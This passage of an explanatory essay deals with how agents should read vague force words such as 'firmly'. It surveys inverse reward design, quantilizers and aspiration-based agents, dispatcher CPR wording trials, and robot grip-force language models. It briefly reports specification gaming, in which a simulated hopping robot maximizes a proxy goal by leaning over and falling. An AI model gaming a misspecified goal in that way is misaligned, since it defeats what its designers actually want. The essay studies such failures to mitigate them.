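In the checking example, the agent can't learn from the instruction that damage starts at 7, because the person who wrote it never got as far as 7. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for this sort of gap. It deals with reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour, which the robot tries to maximize. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She thinks only of places with grass and dirt, so her formula doesn't cover lava. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight through lava.

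Their robot treats the formula as evidence about what Alice wants, produced with particular surroundings in mind. Let *s* be the weights that Alice states for each kind of terrain, *w* the weights she would really endorse and *M* the surroundings she was thinking of. Write φ(*s*, *M*) for the average amount of each terrain the robot would cross in *M* if it followed *s*. The method assumes that Alice tends to state weights that would produce good behaviour in *M*:

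P(*s* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β · *w* · φ(*s*, *M*))

Here β measures how reliably she does so. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the weights she would endorse:

P(*w* | *s*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β · *w* · φ(*s*, *M*)) / Z(*w*)

Z(*w*) is the sum of the exponential term over all the weights Alice could have stated. It corrects for goals under which almost any formula would have scored well. Since *M* contains no lava, changing the weight on lava in *w* changes neither the exponential term nor Z(*w*). Alice's formula therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava.

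Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small simulated maps. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. Their robot sampled possible goals from its beliefs about what the designer wanted, then chose the path with the best worst-case result across them. It drove onto lava less often than a robot that took the stated goal literally. Both did worse when the stated goal relied on a program that sorted every square into one of the three kinds of ground the designer knew about. The researchers made up the stated goals, some of them at random, so the tests don't show whether real designers make such mistakes.

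They compare Alice to the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model, and the method applies fairly directly to graded words. Suppose the writer of the wall-hook leaflet had one of two goals. Under the first, a harder press is always better. Under the second, it is better only up to 45 N, where the hook cracks. Customers almost never press that hard, so the writer would have written "firmly" either way. A robot that thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a cracking point before reading the leaflet should therefore still think so afterwards. If it also plans for the worst plausible goal, it will stay below 45 N.

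*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, points out that the true goals may fall outside the set of goals a designer can state. For example, a customer has only a few words for force but may want any amount of it, with or without an upper limit.

A cautious robot also needs a fallback when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several. One compares each plan with the robot's starting position, which makes the robot tend to stay put when its uncertainty is high. Another compares plans with the behaviour the stated goal would have produced in the designer's own surroundings. The second worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps. For the wall hook, the first option would mean not pressing at all, and the second would mean pressing about as hard as the leaflet's readers do. The second is clearly better for a hook,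 though less obviously so for a task that no person has ever done.

This approach depends entirely on *M*. A leaflet for the general public is written for human thumbs, but a bookkeeper who gives an agent four thousand invoices has the agent in mind. If the bookkeeper knows what the agent can do, not stating a limit is at least some evidence that none is needed. Choosing between the instructor's scale and the agent's scale is therefore partly a factual question about whom the instructor had in mind. An agent can often guess this well from when and for whom the instruction was written.

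A robot can learn more when the same person gives it instructions for several settings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer states a goal separately for each environment and the robot combines these goals as separate observations of what the designer wants. As a rough parallel, 3M sets the same pressure for applying its industrial tape whether a worker or a robot does it. An instruction for workers alone could reflect concern for either human effort or the adhesive. The shared target makes it much more likely that the writer cared about the adhesive.

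Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Their robot would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it would lava. An agent that applied the same caution to thoroughness might stop at fifty invoices because the person who wrote the instruction had never known anyone to check more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

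### Staying close to what people do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more direct way to limit an agent pursuing an imperfect goal. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), the agent starts from a base distribution, which might contain actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Taylor calls this a quantilizer. With *q* = 1 the agent imitates people, and as *q* shrinks it gets closer to always choosing the best action that people ever take.

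The random choice limits the harm. A quantilizer can't take any action more than 1/*q* times as often as it occurs in the base distribution, so for any harm function *c* that is never negative,

expected *c* under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) · expected *c* under the base distribution

With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what ordinary human behaviour would cause. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, so it is useful for a leaflet whose writer never thought about cracked hooks.

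In the earlier example, human presses have a mean of 20 N and a standard deviation of 8 N. If the robot's stated goal is simply to press as hard as possible, a robot that maximized it would use its full 200 N, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would average about 34 N. If the hook cracks at 45 N, people break about one hook in 1,100 and this quantilizer breaks about one in 110. With *q* = 0.01, it would average 41 N and break one in 11. The harm reaches the limit set by the bound in both cases, because the presses that crack the hook are also the ones that score highest on the goal.

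The base distribution plays the same role as the comparison class in the linguistic models. A robot that picks at random from the top fifth of human presses is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2. If the base distribution is instead every force the robot can produce, the same *q* gives at least 160 N. A human base distribution keeps the robot on the instructor's scale, and the bound of 1/*q* gives the robot's owner a reason to prefer that distribution.

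A quantilizer gives up most of what the agent's extra ability could achieve. One built on the human presses in this example would almost never reach the roughly 67 N that a square inch of the industrial tape needs, whatever the value of *q*. If no bookkeeper has ever checked four thousand invoices in a day, the base distribution gives that action a probability of zero, so the agent never takes it. MIRI acknowledges that the method reduces the benefits of very capable systems along with the risks.

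Part of this loss comes from choosing the wrong base distribution. Records of people using rollers on the tape would include many presses at 67 N. MIRI also mentions a variant that requires low impact only in a restricted domain. A bookkeeping agent of this kind could read without limit, as long as its changes to the ledger stayed close to those a person would make. This fits the earlier distinction between reading and writing quite well, although someone would have to decide in advance which effects to restrict.

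MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which matters for software agents because they apply more effort mainly by taking more steps. If an agent uses a fraction *q* at each of *n* steps and the harm depends on the combination, the bound on its expected harm grows from 1/*q* to (1/*q*)ⁿ times the human level. With *q* = 0.5 and ten steps, the bound is 1,024 times the human level. An agent that compares itself with people one step at a time can't tell that opening three thousand files in a row is unusual, because opening each one is ordinary. It would have to compare whole runs of work, and people's runs are limited by the length of the working day.

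*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the stated goal was an imperfect version of the real one, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but its stated goal was to lean forward. A program trained to maximize that goal leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better on the real goal than maximizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. In these tasks, staying close to human behaviour seems to have helped more than selecting the best of that behaviour.

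Carey also shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how much good the unstated considerations can do. If they can only count against an action, and they reduce the value of ordinary human behaviour by *k* on average, a quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q* to them. *When to use quantilization* adds that in this case the quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result. But if unstated benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee disappears, because a few superb human actions could offset some terrible ones in the average, and the agent might then pick only the terrible ones. The condition seems reasonable for force, since what people leave unstated is mostly breakage and bruises. It is less secure for thoroughness, since an experienced bookkeeper who pauses over an odd invoice may uncover a fraud, and finding it could be worth more than the rest of the job even though nobody put it in the instructions.

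### Aiming for an acceptable range

An agent can also limit itself by having a goal with an upper end. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe agents that aim for a set of acceptable results instead of the highest score. In their shopping example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With *o* oranges, *a* apples and a total cost of *c*, the acceptable set is

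{(*o*, *a*, *c*) : *o*, *a* ≥ 0; *c* ≤ *o* + *a* = 10}

An eleventh apple would count as a failure, however cheap it was.

The agent needs a model of its environment. Using a few reference plans, it works backwards from the end of the task to find totals that it could still reach from each situation. It then chooses an action that keeps the acceptable set reachable, observes what happens and works out the range that remains for the rest of the task. Often several actions meet this requirement, so the agent can prefer the more conservative ones. A maximizer can do this only when several actions tie for the best score.

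For the wall hook, the set might be 25 to 35 N. A robot that can push with 50 N and one that can push with 200 N would have the same goal, because a robot's strength doesn't change how much force the customer will accept. The set doesn't have to match what a human would do. For the bookkeeper, it could be reading all four thousand invoices, writing at most one page of queries and making no changes to the ledger. That avoids the main objection to quantilizers, since the agent can use all its ability on the reading without doing too much of anything else.

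Dima and colleagues guarantee only that the expected totals fall within the range, so individual results can still fall outside it. A robot that pressed with 0 N half the time and 60 N the other half would average 30 N and satisfy the goal, but it would leave half the hooks loose and crack the rest. The user can prevent this by adding a second measure, such as a limit on the average squared distance from 30 N. The range also covers only the quantities someone thought to include. A robot could put exactly 30 N on the strip while leaning on the shelf below, and only the extra safety criteria, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic, would discourage that.

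The method also starts from a range that the user has specified, and "firmly" doesn't specify one. The robot could build a range from its belief about the intended force. With an invented mean of 27 N and standard deviation of 6 N, for example, the middle 80 percent runs from about 19 to 35 N, and the robot could aim for the lower part if too much force would be worse than too little. A real robot would have to get the mean and standard deviation from what people do, and what they want, when somebody says "firmly".

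## Experiments with people who are told to act firmly or hard

Emergency medicine has some of the best measurements of what people do when they are told to push firmly or hard. When someone's heart stops, the person who phones for an ambulance can keep some blood moving by pushing down on the middle of the chest about a hundred times a minute, which is the main part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The caller may never have done this before, and the dispatcher giving instructions by phone usually can't see how hard the caller is pushing, so the wording matters a lot. To test different phrases, researchers assign them to volunteers at random and have the volunteers push on a manikin that records how far its chest goes down.

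Current guidelines set a target depth for chest compressions of at least 50 mm and no more than 60 mm, according to *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In 2015 the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) strongly recommended a depth of about 5 cm but only weakly recommended against exceeding 6 cm, according to its *Defining chest compression components*. The trials measure depth rather than force, but on any one manikin a harder push goes deeper.

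### Changing the phrase

Mirza, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Instructions to "push as hard as you can" improve average chest compression depth*, combined two randomized trials with 332 usable records. One group heard a standard dispatch script with the words "push down firmly 2 in. (5 cm)". The other heard a simplified script that said "push as hard as you can" instead. The first group pushed 29.7 mm deep on average and the second 36.4 mm. The median volunteer reached the correct depth in under 1 percent of compressions with the first script and 32 percent with the second. The stronger phrase didn't make people push noticeably faster or keep them from letting the chest rise fully between pushes.

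Neither group came close to 50 mm on average. Other trials from those years accepted any depth from 38 to 51 mm, which may explain why so many compressions were counted as correct. People told to push "firmly" and to an exact depth of 5 cm pushed only about 3 cm.

The two phrases differ in strength, and only one of them includes a number. A British trial helps to separate these two differences. ISRCTN's *Dispatcher resuscitation terminology study* (2017), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan for adults with no recent training to do two minutes of CPR after hearing "at least 5cm", "approximately 5cm" or "hard and fast". *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on telephone instructions, reports the results. The 111 people who heard "hard and fast" pushed deepest, at 46.8 mm on average, compared with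 40.9 mm for "at least 5 cm" and 35.4 mm for "approximately 5 cm". The phrase with no number therefore got people closest to 5 cm.

A smaller trial, *"Push as Hard as You Can" Instruction for Telephone Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (van Tulder, Roth and colleagues, 2014), found almost no effect. The 13 people told to "push down firmly 5 cm" averaged compressions 44.1 mm deep, and the 13 told to "push as hard as you can" averaged 46.1 mm. The trial was too small to contradict the 6.7 mm difference that Mirza and colleagues found, which falls within its 95 percent confidence interval of −6.9 to 10.8 mm.

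| Trial | Wording | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mirza and colleagues | "firmly 2 in. (5 cm)" | 29.7 mm |
| Mirza and colleagues | "as hard as you can" | 36.4 mm |
| British trial, in Dainty and colleagues | "approximately 5 cm" | 35.4 mm |
| British trial, in Dainty and colleagues | "at least 5 cm" | 40.9 mm |
| British trial, in Dainty and colleagues | "hard and fast" | 46.8 mm |
| van Tulder and colleagues | "firmly 5 cm" | 44.1 mm |
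| van Tulder and colleagues | "as hard as you can" | 46.1 mm |

People whose instructions included "firmly" and a depth of 5 cm pushed over 14 mm deeper in one trial than in another. That gap is larger than the gap between any two phrases within the same trial. The choice of volunteers, the rest of the script and the length of the session could all contribute. A robot that learned "firmly" from one of these trials might push to a very different depth than if it had learned from another. The trials are much better evidence of which of two phrases makes people push harder than of how hard "firmly" is.

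A German simulation shows that a difference of this size can arise for other reasons. In *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions* (Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2023), volunteers who heard a reworded script pushed 53.1 mm deep, compared with 46.7 mm for those who heard the original, even though the scripts differed only in the question about whether the patient was breathing. The researchers hadn't randomized the volunteers or set out to study depth, and they say the difference may be due to chance.

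Stressing the instruction doesn't seem to help. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, summarize a second trial by van Tulder, with eight people in each of four groups. The average was 43 mm for the usual "push down firmly 5cm" and 32 mm when the dispatcher repeated it every 20 seconds. It was 20 mm when the dispatcher said that it was "very important" to push firmly to 5 cm every time, and 22 mm when the dispatcher repeated that. Chen and colleagues class the quality of CPR as similar with all of these instructions, and with groups this small the order may mean little. Still, nothing here suggests that emphasis makes people push deeper. The extra words raised the importance of the task and left the depth at 5 cm, so callers who thought they were already pushing 5 cm had no reason to change. (For the same reason,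 the trial doesn't test Cliff's multipliers, which would apply to a phrase like "very firmly".)

### When full effort is about right

"As hard as you can" means with the most force the listener can produce. Script writers presumably don't want maximum force for its own sake. They can use the phrase because an untrained adult's full effort produces fairly close to the depth a patient needs, much as the steel-bolting standard can specify an ironworker's full effort. The instruction is good only when the listener's maximum is near the target.

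Even ordinary adults given the same instruction push to different depths. In the British trial, the standard deviation for "hard and fast" was 15 mm. If depths were roughly normally distributed, about 58 percent of that group pushed less than 50 mm, 23 percent fell within the target range of 50 to 60 mm, and 19 percent went deeper. For "approximately 5 cm", the same calculation gives 85, 11 and 4 percent. "Hard and fast" would then have put twice as many people in the target range, but also several times as many beyond it.

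Other trials confirm that people can push too deep. In a Danish trial that Dainty and colleagues include, a new script, which changed several instructions at once, raised the average depth from 52 to 58 mm. The standard deviation was 12 mm, so many volunteers must have exceeded 60 mm. *Effect of feedback on delaying deterioration in quality of compressions* found that when people worked without feedback, a median of 73 percent of their compressions in the first half minute were deeper than the target.

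*Magical manoeuvre* (Krikscionaitiene, Pranskunas and colleagues, 2015) reports that lightweight rescuers often can't compress the chest by 5 to 6 cm. During training, an instructor pushed ten times on a student's shoulders while she did compressions, so that she reached the full depth. Tested alone shortly afterwards, students who had received this five-second lesson pushed 6.4 mm deeper than those who hadn't. The study wasn't randomized, but it suggests that lack of strength wasn't the only problem and that some students had been stopping short of what they could do, perhaps because they didn't know how the right depth felt.

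The target depth for chest compressions is lower for a child than for an adult, but the rescuer is just as strong. Rodriguez, Sutton and colleagues (2014), in *Simplified dispatcher instructions improve bystander chest compression quality during simulated pediatric resuscitation*, recruited 128 adults in public places and tested them on a manikin with the chest of a six-year-old. The average compression depth was 43 mm with "push as hard as you can" and 36 mm with "push approximately 2 inches". The stronger phrase also raised the share of volunteers who met the official depth target from 20 to 39 percent. According to Chen and colleagues, that target was 47 mm or more, so these percentages don't show whether anyone pushed too deep.

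Pushing harder had one drawback in the child trial. Only 53 percent of the "as hard as you can" group let the chest rise fully between pushes, against 75 percent of the other group. Rodriguez and colleagues also leave open how the phrase would work with younger children. ILCOR's 2015 advice for infants was to compress the chest by at least a third of its depth, or about 4 cm. An adult using full strength would presumably push much deeper than that, so the dispatcher might have to change the phrase for an infant even if the caller's strength were the same.

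A machine may be able to push much harder than a person. A mechanical chest compression device pushes to a fixed depth, and giving it a much stronger motor would be no reason to make it push further. But if someone told a powerful general-purpose robot to push as hard as it could, the same words that help an untrained caller save a life might lead the robot to crush the patient's chest.

People also tire, which limits how long they can follow such an instruction. Van Tulder's first trial lasted ten minutes, and one volunteer in the "as hard as you can" group stopped from exhaustion after seven. Depth also varied more within each person in that group, with a standard deviation of 10.3 mm compared with 6.7 mm for "firmly 5 cm". Average exertion ratings didn't differ between the groups, so the stronger phrase may not have made most people work harder.

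Kim and colleagues note that laypeople tend to push too lightly even when the dispatcher says "push hard and fast", and that injuries from compressions are rarely fatal. Pushing too lightly does more harm than pushing somewhat too hard, so the dispatcher's script should err toward too much force. But that reasoning applies only to the force a person can produce. Nobody has reason to think that injuries would stay rarely fatal if the one pushing were ten times as strong.

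More force also makes other mistakes more serious. In two further trials that Chen and colleagues summarize, simplified scripts produced deeper compressions but worse hand placement. The share of correct hand positions fell from 84 to 35 percent in one and from 86 to 63 percent in the other. In *Quality of dispatch‐assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers following a standard protocol* (Asai, Fukushima and colleagues, 2017), eight of 23 volunteers pushed on the abdomen. The researchers think this would rarely injure abdominal organs, because laypeople push so lightly, but could do harm if they pushed hard enough to reach the proper depth. A script that gets callers to push harder therefore has to be clearer about where to push.

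### Why people miss a depth they have been given

Numbers, the obvious alternative to vague words, worked badly in these trials. To find out why, Kim and colleagues asked 100 people in Seoul, none of whom had trained in CPR within two years, to produce a distance of 50 mm in three ways. The lines they drew averaged 46.5 mm, their presses on a plate with very little resistance averaged 54.9 mm, and their compressions on a manikin averaged 44.5 mm. Looking at a printed 50 mm line hardly changed the manikin average, which rose to 44.7 mm.

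People pushed too far on the plate, which was easy to push, and not far enough on the manikin, which was hard to push. Tiredness can't explain the shortfall, because Kim and colleagues measured only the first five compressions. Effort may explain part of it, although the volunteers also used one hand for the plate and two for the manikin. If people judge depth partly by effort, a very strong person might push too far whether the instruction states a depth or is vague, because the chest would feel easier to push, as the plate did.

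Trained staff do better at relative amounts than at absolute ones. Deakin, Sidebottom and Potter (2018), in *Can rescuers accurately deliver subtle changes to chest compression depth*, assigned 100 health professionals to target ranges of 40–50, 45–55 or 50–60 mm. The groups' median depths were 36.6, 41.3 and 47.6 mm. Only 18 people hit their target, and each median was about 8 mm below the middle of its range, but the medians were in the right order and roughly the right distance apart. This suggests that a dispatcher who could see the result might be able to correct a caller's depth with "a bit deeper", even if the caller couldn't reach the right depth from a number alone.

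In *The capability of professional- and lay-rescuers to estimate the chest compression-depth target* (2015), 71 percent of laypeople succeeded when the target was "at least 5 cm" and 47 percent when it was "at least 5 cm, but not to exceed 6 cm". Professionals did about equally well with either target. The drop among laypeople is weaker evidence than it seems that a stated upper limit makes people perform worse, because someone who pushed 6.5 cm would meet the first target but miss the second. The success rate could therefore fall even if everyone pushed exactly as before.

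An instruction can also state its purpose. The Japanese script that Asai and colleagues tested asked callers to "push hard enough so that the patient's chest compresses more than 5 cm", which defines "hard" by the depth of the compression rather than by anyone's strength. The median depth was still only 33 mm, both for volunteers with earlier training and for those without. Most of the 23 volunteers were women, and the trial didn't compare this phrase with another, but a clear target was not enough for people who couldn't tell whether they had reached it.

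Measuring people's performance for them often helps. In a Chinese trial that Chen and colleagues summarize, people followed the same guidelines with or without a device that reported their performance. In the first minute, 89 percent of chest compressions were at the correct depth with the device and 38 percent without it. But a small card with the same purpose made no difference to depth in a trial in Singapore.

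A robot usually has sensors that measure its own movement, whereas those volunteers needed a device to measure theirs. "Hard and fast" worked better than "approximately 5 cm" for people because they are bad at judging 5 cm and rarely strong enough to do much damage. A robot could probably judge 5 cm easily, but "hard" would give it no safe limit. The phrase that worked best in the CPR trials may therefore be the wrong one to use in a robot's instructions.

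Short, vague phrases also save people time. Dainty and colleagues describe a comparison of 1,296 emergency calls before and after dispatchers replaced "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" with "push hard and fast". The average time from the start of the call to the first compression fell from 239 to 219 seconds, though something else may also have changed between the two periods. A dispatcher might therefore prefer the vaguer words even if callers could follow the precise ones. That reason is much weaker for a machine, which can read a number almost instantly.

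### What a manikin leaves out

A manikin can't break a rib or die, so these trials show whether people reached the target, not whether the target was right. There is some doubt about the target, because Deakin and colleagues mention research in which survival was best at 45.6 mm, below the current range. Real chests also differ in stiffness, so a push that moves one chest 50 mm may move another much less. Volunteers know that nobody's life is at stake, so they might push harder than they would dare to on a relative, or less hard because they are less frightened.

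The trials also use a target amount that a committee has already chosen. Nobody asks the dispatcher afterwards whether the push was what they meant by "hard", and the dispatcher may have no opinion beyond the guideline. A fixed target makes the results easy to score, but no guideline defines "firmly" for a person who wants a hand squeezed that way. Studies in which people move a robot arm to match a phrase come closer to recording what the speaker wants.

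None of these trials was designed to give the same graded word to listeners chosen for their different strength. The closest is a trial with older rescuers that Chen and colleagues include. In one group, a second person pushed on the shoulders of the rescuer doing the compressions, which in effect made the rescuer stronger. The average depth rose from 47.8 to 54.2 mm. But the second person was there to make the compressions deeper, so the result doesn't show how a single stronger listener would interpret the same words.

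The trials also didn't compare "hard" with "as hard as you can", so we don't know what fraction of their maximum people use when they are told "hard" (the *p* in the earlier comparison of scales). There is even less evidence on "firmly", because every script that used it also gave a depth. "Hard and fast" is the only phrase in these trials that specified the amount with a graded word alone.

A fairly simple experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would first measure how hard each volunteer could squeeze a force sensor, then have a stranger ask for a firm squeeze. If volunteers judge firmness on their own scale, the force should rise with their grip strength, and if they use the stranger's scale, it should stay about the same. Squeezing a hand would suit this test better than pressing on a chest, because almost anyone can squeeze a hand harder than its owner would like, so weak volunteers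 would be less likely to reach their limit before the force they would otherwise choose. The strongest volunteers would be only a few times stronger than the weakest, though, so the experiment would still leave some doubt about what people expect from a machine with fifty times their strength.

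## Robots trained on force and speed words

Anyone who builds a robot to follow the word "firmly" has to connect the word to a number, and which number depends on how the robot controls contact.

Many robot arms use position control, in which the program gives each joint a target position and the motor keeps correcting until the joint gets there. This works well in empty space, but if a wall is in the way, the joint never reaches its target and the motor keeps pushing. How hard it pushes depends on settings the engineer probably chose for accuracy.

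Impedance control makes the robot behave like a spring with a shock absorber. For a gripper whose fingers are a distance *p* apart and move at speed *v*, with targets *p*₀ and *v*₀, the force is

*F* = *K*(*p*₀ − *p*) + *D*(*v*₀ − *v*)

Here *K* is the stiffness and *D* the damping. Once the gripper holds an object, nothing moves and the second term is zero. The force is then the stiffness times the distance between where the fingers are and where they would be without the object. If that distance is 15 mm, a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre (N/m) gives a force of 30 N, and a stiffness of 200 N/m gives 3 N. The second term matters more at the moment of contact. It grows with speed, so a robot told to work quickly may also hit things harder, even though nobody mentioned force.

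Under admittance control, the robot instead measures the force and adjusts its position by *k*(*F*₀ − *F*), which is proportional to the difference between the target force and the measured force. If the target is 10 N and the sensors read 6 N, the fingers close a little further. An engineer can therefore connect "firmly" to a stiffness under impedance control, or to a target in newtons under admittance control.

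### "Firmly" as the default setting

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, replayed recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a public set of simulated household tasks, with the gripper at three levels of stiffness. The highest was 2,000 N/m, the simulator's default for that gripper, and the others were 25 and 10 percent of it. The team then added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for the stiffest replays and "gently" or "softly" to the others.

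The scale therefore depends on the robot's normal setting, not its maximum. If the simulator's developers had chosen a default of 4,000 N/m, "firmly" would have meant roughly twice the force. It is also odd that "firmly" means the grip the robot would have used anyway, since under the linguistic theories described earlier, a speaker adds the word because an ordinary grip wouldn't be enough.

The researchers trained models on nine tasks, each of which was to pick up a grocery item and put it in a basket. The models predicted where the fingers should go and how hard they should press, and an admittance controller tracked the predicted force. The table gives results for two models, which differed in how soft the "gentle" training examples were.

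| Words in the instruction | Stiffness of the "gentle" examples | Average grip force | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "firmly", "tightly" | 25 percent | 31.3 N | 87 percent |
| "gently", "softly" | 25 percent | 8.5 N | 79 percent |
| "firmly", "tightly" | 10 percent | 32.4 N | 86 percent |
| "gently", "softly" | 10 percent | 3.7 N | 52 percent |
| "lightly" (not in training) | 10 percent | 14.5 N | 61 percent |
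| "forcefully" (not in training) | 10 percent | 18.1 N | 64 percent |

The models learned to use different forces for different words. But for "gently", one model applied 8.5 N and the other 3.7 N, with the same robot and the same groceries. The difference came from the researchers' choice of 25 or 10 percent. The softer grip failed to complete the task almost half the time.

The two unfamiliar words, "lightly" and "forcefully", are a better test of whether the model had learned a scale of force or only two settings. Wu and colleagues describe the results as intermediate forces that fit the words' meanings. "Lightly" did produce less force than "forcefully", but about four times as much as "gently", which is hard to reconcile with ordinary English. "Forcefully" should surely call for at least as much force as "firmly", but it produced little more than half as much. Its 18.1 N is almost exactly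 midway between the forces for the familiar words, as one might expect if the model hadn't learned which group the word belonged to. Two other versions of the model, with different kinds of touch input, also used less force for "lightly" than for "forcefully", but both used only about 39 percent as much force for "forcefully" as for "firmly".

The lower success rates with these words may have little to do with force. The model trained on the 25 percent examples succeeded 79 percent of the time with 8.5 N, so 14.5 N should be plenty to hold a carton. Unfamiliar wording can lower success rates by itself. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that one robot model turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but 2 percent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

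Even for a familiar word, these labels specify stiffness, not force. When the researchers replayed ten similar tasks at the default stiffness, the average grip force per task ranged from about 23 N to 90 N. This may be because, under the spring equation, the same stiffness produces a harder squeeze when the fingers are held further from their target. If that target is fully closed, a wide object holds them further from it than a narrow one does. A person may grip a wide box harder than a narrow bottle because the box is heavier or more slippery, but in this dataset a wide object could get the harder grip just because it is wide.

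### A gripper that can only open or close

One version of the model hardly responded to the adverb. Its grip force averaged 35.8 N for "firm" instructions and 34.6 N for "gentle" ones, and it succeeded about equally often with both. In its training examples, the gripper's command was simply "open" or "close" for gentle and firm grasps alike, so the model had no difference to learn. During the test, the gripper ran at its default stiffness for every instruction.

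This version also had no touch input, and Wu and colleagues blamed that for the failure. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tacinf*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, put more weight on the missing force commands. They point to a model that received no touch input but had learned to predict a target force for each finger. It averaged 30.4 N for "firm" instructions and 3.1 N for "gentle" ones. Models with touch input but no training on target forces succeeded in only 1 percent of the gentle trials. (All of these models still relied on a controller that measured the force at the fingertips.)

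The later explanation fits the evidence better. If it's right, a robot may fail to act gently even when its language model represents the word well, because its commands can't specify how much force to use. Adding more examples of "gently" to its training data wouldn't help if every example ended in the same command to close the gripper.

### From the simulator to a real arm

The Tacinf researchers also tested their models on a real arm. Following an earlier system, Tactile-VLA, they linked "gently" and "softly" to low forces and "firmly" and "tightly" to high ones. They trained the models for this test on simulated examples alone, then had the arm pick up a drink carton, a Coca-Cola and some cookies. The table shows the average grip force for the model that succeeded most often.

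| Object | "Firm", simulated | "Firm", real | "Gentle", simulated | "Gentle", real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink carton | 25.3 N | 19.7 N | 9.0 N | 13.2 N |
| Coca-Cola | 7.7 N | 8.0 N | 4.5 N | 6.4 N |
| Cookies | 24.5 N | 6.9 N | 7.5 N | 6.3 N |

The firm grip was harder than the gentle one for every object, as it was for the three other models whose measured forces Wu and colleagues report. In simulation, the four models' firm grips averaged about two and a half times as hard as their gentle ones, but on the real arm they were only 1.3 to 1.7 times as hard. For the cookies in the table, the two grips differed by 0.6 N, which a bystander would probably not notice. The real fingertip sensors also have errors, so the researchers use the readings for relative trends.

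Success rates carried over from the simulator to the real arm much better than forces did. Across eight models, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.998, or 0.961 without the two models that never succeeded. A developer who looked only at success would think the simulator was almost perfect, even though the firm grip on the cookies was 3.5 times as hard in the simulator as on the real arm.

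The robot also held the carton "gently" with more force than it held the Coca-Cola "firmly". This may be reasonable, since listeners judge "tall" relative to the category and could likewise judge "firmly" relative to the object. But nobody tested whether a gentle grip on a carton needs 13 N, so the forces could equally well come from the objects' shapes and the controller's settings.

The human judgement in this study comes from the teleoperators, who controlled the arm remotely to record demonstrations. The researchers compared the force each model predicted with the force the operators had used under the same instruction. On the real arm, the models' predictions differed from the operators' forces by 0.9 to 4.1 N on average. For the model in the table, the average difference was 3.6 N, more than the 2.9 N difference between its measured firm and gentle grips.

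The operators' forces are the closest thing in either study to a human meaning of "firmly", but they are a weak guide to what people want. Wu and colleagues point out that operators without force feedback have to judge contact mainly by sight. They may therefore apply a force quite different from the one they would use with their own hands. The operators were also carrying out the instruction, so their choices show how they interpreted the word, not what the person giving the instruction meant.

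The force that models predicted for "firmly" also depended on their mix of training data. In a further test with unfamiliar objects in varying positions, models trained on different combinations of simulated, remote-controlled and handheld demonstrations predicted between 13.4 and 25.8 N for firm instructions. Models trained with more simulated data generally predicted a harder grip. Given the same instruction, one robot could therefore grip with almost twice the force of another that has the same gripper.

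For some tasks, the researchers left the adverb out of the instruction. Wiping a blackboard takes a fair amount of force, so they let the model learn how much from demonstrations. The arm wiped well enough to score points when its controller corrected for measured force, and scored zero when they turned that correction off. The task itself determines how much force is needed, and the chalk left on the board shows whether the robot used the right amount, a check that "firmly pick up the milk" lacks.

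### People who push the arm themselves

In *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025) asked ten volunteers, aged 21 to 32, to each move a robot arm by hand to match 42 phrases, such as "smoothly right" or "backward quickly". The volunteers chose how hard to push, and a sensor recorded the force. The vocabulary had 18 directions and 12 modifiers, including "softly", "lightly", "harshly" and "greatly", but not "firmly".

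In the reverse task, the arm moved with a randomly chosen force of between 0.5 and 15 N for one to four seconds, and the volunteers described what they had felt using the same vocabulary. This resembles the onlooker in the linguistic models who describes a press as "firm", while the first task resembles obeying a command. The researchers used both sets of data to train a program that translates a phrase into a force over time, or a force into a phrase.

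The same phrase could produce what Tejwani and colleagues call "remarkably different force profiles across users", although they don't say how different. To deal with this they used min-max normalization, which in its usual form rescales each measurement *x* to

(*x* − min) / (max − min)

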